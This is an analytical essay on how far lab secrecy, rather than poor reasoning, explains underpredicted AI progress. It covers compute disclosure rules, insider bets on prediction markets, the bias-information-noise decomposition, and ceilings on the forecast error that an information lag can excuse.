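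Forecasters who don't know the labs' compute usually plot capability against release date, which is public. This works while the labs increase compute at a steady rate. Suppose that ten times the compute makes a model's time horizon four times longer, and that the labs increase compute tenfold every two years. Time horizons will then quadruple every two years. If one lab secretly increases its compute a hundredfold in two years, its time horizon will grow sixteenfold, and a forecast based on dates will be too low by a factor of four. An analyst who knew the compute would have forecast it correctly. If the labs ran short of money and increased compute more slowly, the forecast based on dates would be too high.

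Some of the difficulty comes from the measurements themselves rather than from secrecy. METR revised its test in January 2026, and Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. A one-doubling gap in time horizon on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that ratio, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old test would double in a little under six on the new one. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39 doublings. But an analyst who combined the two sets of results could mistake the change in the test for faster progress. METR also produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's sample, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

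Costa used only public data and notes that the labs' own records may be much more complete. A lab knows the compute behind each of its models and can run any test on all of them, including those it never released. So it can fit the curve that outsiders cannot, but only for its own models.

### Methods and unreleased models

Outsiders heard rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning models about five months after the company's first convincing results, but they waited more than a year to test a model. OpenAI got those first results from RLSlow in mid-2023. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the company was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024.

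The rumours were hard to use. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do, and its sources described a model that solved maths problems at the level of primary-school pupils. GPT-4 could already answer about 90% of questions on a popular test of that kind, so a sensible reader had little reason to be impressed. The results mattered because they kept improving as OpenAI used more compute to train the model and to run it for longer on each problem. OpenAI didn't show this publicly until it released o1, and even then it left out most of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a similar model in January 2025, about a year and a half after RLSlow's first results.

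In 2026 OpenAI has sometimes told the public about a model before releasing it. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI began the release on 3 September. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Forecasters can learn from these disclosures what an unreleased model can do at its best. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and forecasters can't work out a success rate from a list of successes that leaves out the problems on which the model failed.

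### What the labs have to disclose

The labs have also begun to publish figures about their own work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Outsiders had no such figure in earlier years, and it bears directly on how fast the next models might arrive. But Anthropic defined the categories and used its own models to do the rating. OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI agents have the same weakness. Such figures could still reveal a trend even if the level is wrong, provided the company doesn't change its method or stop publishing when the results become awkward.

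Governments now require some disclosure, though most of what would help a forecaster goes to officials:

| Rule | What a large developer must disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Its approach to managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models it uses internally | State officials |
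| EU AI Act | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute | The European Commission, which has to publish a list of such models |
| EU code of practice | Model size, training compute and other technical details | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its approach to managing severe risks | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State officials |

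Neither state law requires a developer to publish a model's training compute. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's compute, so an outsider can infer at most that a developer has passed that threshold or intends to. The training run could be just above the threshold or a hundred times larger.

The EU rules come closer to filling the gap that Costa found, because a developer that follows the code has to record the figure he was looking for. The code encourages companies to consider publishing this documentation but doesn't require them to. Signing the code is voluntary, though the AI Act still applies to companies that refuse, as Meta did. The Commission may also hear about a large model before the developer has finished training it, because the duty to notify begins once the developer knows the model will pass the threshold. The officials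 who read these files gain inside information, but everyone else is no better informed unless the officials are allowed to publish it.

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed in their companies in September 2026 could check the labs' claims about their own models, including the automation figures. Whether this improves public forecasts will depend on how much the evaluators can publish and how soon. Outside experts had early access to GPT-4, but that did not help the XPT's participants.

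### Betting on product launches

Private information also reaches the public when someone who has it bets on a prediction market. Since the suspicious bets on GPT-5.2, the analytics company Unusual Whales has looked for similar patterns across OpenAI's launches. According to Gizmodo, it flagged 77 positions held by 60 accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

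However, someone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed winning bets will find some that were only lucky. A careful bettor could also have noticed public clues that a launch was near.

The companies' own actions are stronger evidence. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had explicitly banned staff from betting on confidential information before it dismissed the employee. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, including law firms and banks, and few had such explicit rules.

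The largest case involves unproven charges against a Google employee, but it mostly concerns search data. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that he is accused of using Google's annual list of popular searches before the company published it. Gizmodo reports that the account prosecutors say was his had also made more than $150,000 by picking the launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0 model, though this bet was less lopsided than some people had claimed.

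Researchers have also looked for informed trading across whole markets. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists several OpenAI launches among the suspected episodes. It also cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspicious trades on Polymarket made about $143 million in two years. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time, but they selected trades partly for being profitable, which raises that rate. The $143 million also covers every subject, including wars and elections.

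To test whether prices themselves move early, Nechepurenko calculates how much of a market's total movement happened before the news became public:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

The final price is 1 if the event happens. If a market opens at 0.20 and stands at 0.60 just before the announcement, the score is 0.5, because half the rise to 1 had happened by then. If it opens at 0.40 and drifts down to 0.10 as weeks pass without a launch, and the launch then happens, the score is −0.5.

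This test has produced very little so far. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) began with 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, regulatory and corporate events. Only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 of those scores held up when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. The typical score was negative in every group, so prices had usually moved away from the eventual outcome. Part of this movement is the normal decline in prices as a deadline approaches, but after he corrected for it, the typical score for recent military and corporate markets was still −0.34.

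There is no good evidence that prices usually move the right way before a company makes an announcement. This doesn't rule out insider trading on AI launches, since few of the 88 markets can have been about AI and a typical score would not reveal a handful of leaks. A high score wouldn't prove insider trading either, because prices also rise early when outsiders reason well from public clues.

The suspected bets also involve a narrow kind of secret, usually the date of a launch that is only days away. If the bets moved the price, other forecasters gained a few days' notice that a product was coming, but they learned nothing about how much compute the lab had used or what it planned to train next. That information would have been more useful to people forecasting test scores two years ahead.

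## How can missing information be told apart from poor reasoning?

A single wrong forecast is rarely enough to tell whether the forecaster lacked information or reasoned poorly. Forecasting researchers have a statistical method for separating the causes of error across many forecasts, but it works best when the forecasts cover unrelated events, and AI milestones tend to arrive together. Simpler tests can settle parts of the question.

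### The BIN model

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error into bias, lack of information, and noise. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, so these answers vary because the forecaster has information. A biased forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high every time. A noisy forecaster hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This forecaster's answers also switch between 0% and 50%, but the changes are unrelated to the outcome.

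For real events, the researchers imagine adding up every past and future signal that bears on the answer. They call the total Z*, scale it to have a variance of 1, and assume that the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z is the forecaster's own impression of that total. The definitions are then:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

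Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything, and noise has no upper limit. The forecaster turns the impression into a probability:

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If forecasters have little information but no bias or noise, Z varies little from one question to the next, and their forecasts stay close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen.

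Satopää and colleagues applied this to a tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They kept yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days, arranged them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and used forecasts from 30 days before the answer was known. Their comparison of untrained individuals with superforecasters covers 140 questions:

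| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

The shares refer to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The estimates imply Brier scores of roughly 0.25 and 0.13, but the groups scored 0.19 and 0.08. The model therefore overestimates both groups' errors but gets the gap between the groups about right.

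Satopää and colleagues calculated the shares by replacing one group's values with the other's, one at a time. The result depends on the order. Suppose forecasters have no information and their answers swing at random between 0% and 100%. Giving them full information doesn't reduce the error while the noise remains, so removing the noise afterwards accounts for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, each step removes half the error. The researchers average over every possible order, which in this example attributes three-quarters of the improvement to removing noise.

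In the model, "information" means the relevant facts that forecasters use, which is different from having access to secrets. The untrained individuals and the superforecasters could read the same news, yet the superforecasters' information was almost twice as high. Someone who never saw GPT-4's test scores and someone who ignored a published scaling law would both lack information in this sense.

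Hidden facts can also look like bias. The model treats questions as unrelated, so hidden facts should make some forecasts too high and others too low. But if one lab's secret budget makes a whole set of AI forecasts too low, the model will count that consistent error as bias.

Noise, the largest item in the table, probably matters less for the best-known AI forecasts, because most of them are medians or averages. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. The errors that remain in a group's forecast are mainly ones its members share. These can come from information that none of the members had or from a misunderstanding they shared, and those two causes are the hardest to tell apart.

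The method needs many resolved questions because bias and noise can produce the same wrong answer to any one question, and only a consistent pattern across questions distinguishes them. In simulations with between 10 and 200 questions, the estimates became more precise as the number of questions grew. The real comparisons used 87 to 191. By 2023 Metaculus had resolved 152 AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no, according to Open Philanthropy. That might be enough to compare two groups of outsiders. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would also need insiders' answers to the same questions.

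It is unclear whether anyone has applied the BIN model to forecasts about AI. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare versions of a language model trained to predict events in politics, business and sport. On a test of 965 questions, versions with similar accuracy had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. The same could be true of the XPT's superforecasters and domain experts, whose overall accuracy was nearly identical.

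### Correcting a wrong assumption

If forecasters state their assumptions, someone else can replace a wrong one with the true figure and recalculate. Any error that remains must have another cause. On the XPT's question about the largest training run, both GPT-4's undisclosed cost and the growth rate contributed to the error. In dollars, correcting the starting cost closes 26% of the gap between the superforecasters' $35 million and the corrected figure of $510 million if it is done before correcting the growth rate, and 84% if it is done after. Someone who wanted to blame or excuse the forecasters could therefore choose the order that suited them. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, and a logarithmic scale, on which the order makes no difference, gives 56%.

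When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Their low spending estimates therefore can't explain why they thought transformative AI so unlikely, because the 35% figure already includes those estimates. They must have rejected some other part of the model, or the whole approach. They may have disagreed with the model's assumption about how much compute transformative AI would need. The XPT did not ask about this, though *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes it as a very important driver of the results.

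Replacing a forecaster's assumption with the true figure sometimes makes the forecast worse. Hypermind's participants in 2021 seem to have expected compute to grow faster than it did. With the true growth rate, they would presumably have lowered their predictions of test scores, which were already too low. But most survey respondents give only a date or a probability, so there is no assumption to replace.

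### Comparing people with and without access

The cleanest experiment would be for a lab to show its unpublished results to a random half of a group of forecasters and ask everyone the same questions. OpenAI had a similar opportunity in 2022, when it recruited outside experts to test GPT-4. Comparing those experts' forecasts before and after they first used the model with forecasts from similar people without access would have shown how much access helped.

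Following the same person over time is more reliable than comparing lab employees with outsiders, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab. Alexander Wei, who did most of the work on OpenAI's Olympiad model, was Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021. At Steinhardt's request, he predicted a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, he recalls in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Minerva passed that score three years early. By 2025 Wei had a much better view of AI mathematics, and it can't be because he had always believed in fast progress. But outsiders had also learned a lot in those four years, so his case would need to be compared with theirs.

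Lab employees don't always have access to the relevant result either. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a thread in which Noam Brown, another member of the team, wrote that the gold medal was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". A useful comparison would therefore separate employees who had seen the project's results from those who had not.

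### Waiting for the fact to come out

People might revise their forecasts after a surprising announcement whether they had lacked information or reasoned poorly, so the forecasts they make next are better evidence of which it was. If they had lacked only the announced fact, some of their new forecasts should be too high and others too low. People who misjudge the pace of progress will keep guessing too low.

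Publishing the missing information has corrected some forecasts but not others. After OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, most of the error in the median forecast disappeared, as would be expected if the missing score was most of the problem. On MATH, Minerva's score had been public for four months when the XPT closed, but the superforecasters still gave the eventual result a low probability. Steinhardt and the Metaculus community did much better after Minerva's score was announced, although they were forecasting for a nearer date.

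However, labs usually have new secrets by the time old ones come out. When Google announced Minerva, OpenAI was already training GPT-4. If labs always stayed some distance ahead of what they had published, outsiders could guess too low several times in a row without reasoning badly, but a constant lead can explain only a limited error.

### How much a private result can excuse

Imagine outsiders who know exactly how fast AI is improving but see the frontier as it was seven months ago. They will expect each milestone seven months too late. If they are later than that, they must also be wrong about something else. This suggests a rough ceiling, which is simple arithmetic, not a published result:

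largest share of the error that secrecy can excuse = information lag / how late the forecast was

The ceiling can't exceed 100%, and it assumes a steady pace of progress.

Secrecy could excuse much of a forecaster's error about GPT-4's MMLU score, because OpenAI already had the model when the XPT closed and public information lagged by about seven months. The XPT asked for scores in particular years, but consider two hypothetical forecasters who instead predicted when a model would score 86%. One who said October 2023 would have been seven months late, and secrecy could excuse the whole error. For one who said March 2026, the error would have been three years, and secrecy could excuse only about a fifth of it. Seeing GPT-4's score would have corrected both forecasts, but the second forecaster had also misjudged the pace of progress.

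For the Olympiad, the lab's known head start over outside forecasters was much shorter than the error in their forecasts. Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know where capabilities are "months before anyone else", but that this result was brand new. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the three-person team began its attempt a few months before the July 2025 competition. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls thinking that a couple of months' effort might be enough, though Brown says Wei had already been working on the technique for a while.

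The XPT closed almost 33 months before the medal, long before that model existed. The table shows the ceiling for a forecaster who expected gold in mid-2030, five years too late:

| What insiders knew | Their head start | Largest share of a five-year error |
|---|---|---|
| The Olympiad model's results | 3–6 months, as a guess | 5–10% |
| RLSlow's first convincing results, before o1's release | About 14 months | About 23% |
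| A hardware plan like Sutskever's of July 2017, before GPT-3 | About 34 months | About 57% |

Even 23% is generous to the XPT's participants, because RLSlow's first convincing results came about eight months after they finished. But RLSlow also shows that the calculation can fail when a lab discovers a method that speeds up progress. Outsiders will then have the wrong pace as well as an old starting point, and they could be late by more than the lag without making a mistake.

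If unpublished results often caused large forecasting errors, some of those errors should come from papers that appeared just before a question's deadline and reported scores far above any earlier one. Open Philanthropy looked at the biggest misses in its Metaculus tournament and did not think any came from such a paper. This is only weak evidence, since a lab could also publish such a result soon after forecasting closed and well before the deadline.

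### Plans reach further than results

One objection to this ceiling is that labs also have private plans, which can concern models that don't exist yet. Outsiders who didn't know about Sutskever's 2017 hardware plan were missing information relevant to GPT-3 almost three years before its release. The last row of the table has such a high ceiling because a plan may be nearly the whole answer to a question about spending. On those questions, the ceiling hardly limits how much of an outsider's error could be excused by secrecy.

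But a plan is less certain than a test score, so a sensible forecaster would discount it. If carrying out a plan would bring a milestone forward by three years, and labs carry out half of such plans, someone who saw the plan should move their forecast forward by about 18 months. For a forecast that was five years too late, that would correct 30% of the error, rather than the 60% it would correct without the discount. The discount should be larger if the plan, like Brockman's of January 2018, gives little indication of what the lab will do with the hardware.

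Nobody at OpenAI has described a 2022 plan to win a gold medal at the Olympiad, and the small team that won it formed late. But OpenAI may already have intended to train models to reason at length. If documents from that period become public, as the 2017 emails did, they could show that missing information explains much more of the forecasters' error than a lag of a few months could.

### Errors that fit neither explanation

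A forecaster who lacks a number may still know that it probably exists, and can allow for it. Cotra's public range for the cost of unpublished training runs was two to eight times the cost of the largest known one. If the largest known run cost $10 million in 2022, as one XPT team assumed, and GPT-4 cost $45 million, the public figure was too low by a factor of 4.5. Doubling it to allow for secret work would have removed 46% of that error on a logarithmic scale, and quadrupling it would have removed 92%.

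A forecaster who made no allowance for secret work reasoned poorly and also lacked information. How much of the error came from poor reasoning depends on how large an allowance was sensible at the time, and Cotra's range was itself a guess. A forecast range that leaves no room for secret work is easier to fault than a single best guess.

An insider's conviction, such as Sutskever's or Amodei's early belief in scaling, is harder to classify. Someone comparing insiders with outsiders would credit the resulting forecasts to inside access, but the belief was not an established fact that OpenAI could have disclosed. Nor has it been proven a better inference from the evidence, since people at DeepMind had read much the same papers and doubted it. One success can't show whether the judgement was good or lucky, so a fair assessment would need a record of the insiders' convictions that includes failures,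 such as Sutskever's prediction about adversarial examples.

### Why there is no reliable percentage

There are too few milestones to estimate precisely what share of the underprediction secrecy caused. Of the four XPT benchmark questions, missing information seems to explain the underprediction on MMLU and QuALITY, but little of it on MATH and the Olympiad. That suggests a share of half, but even if the four questions were unrelated and chosen at random from all AI milestones, the usual 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 7% to 93%.

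They are also closely related. Satopää and colleagues compare this to an exam in which the answer to one question gives away the answer to another. If each pair of n questions has a correlation of r, the questions provide about as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, four questions give as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as just under two. Adding more benchmarks therefore helps very little if the same few models determine all the scores. Questions spread over many years, with different labs and methods behind the answers, would help more.

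The share of error due to secrecy also depends on the questions asked. In a contest of benchmark questions that resolve within six months, secrecy could explain much of the error, because many of the top-scoring models would already exist when forecasting closed. If the same people answered questions about 2050, secrecy would explain far less of their error, because hardly anything a lab knows today would help them.
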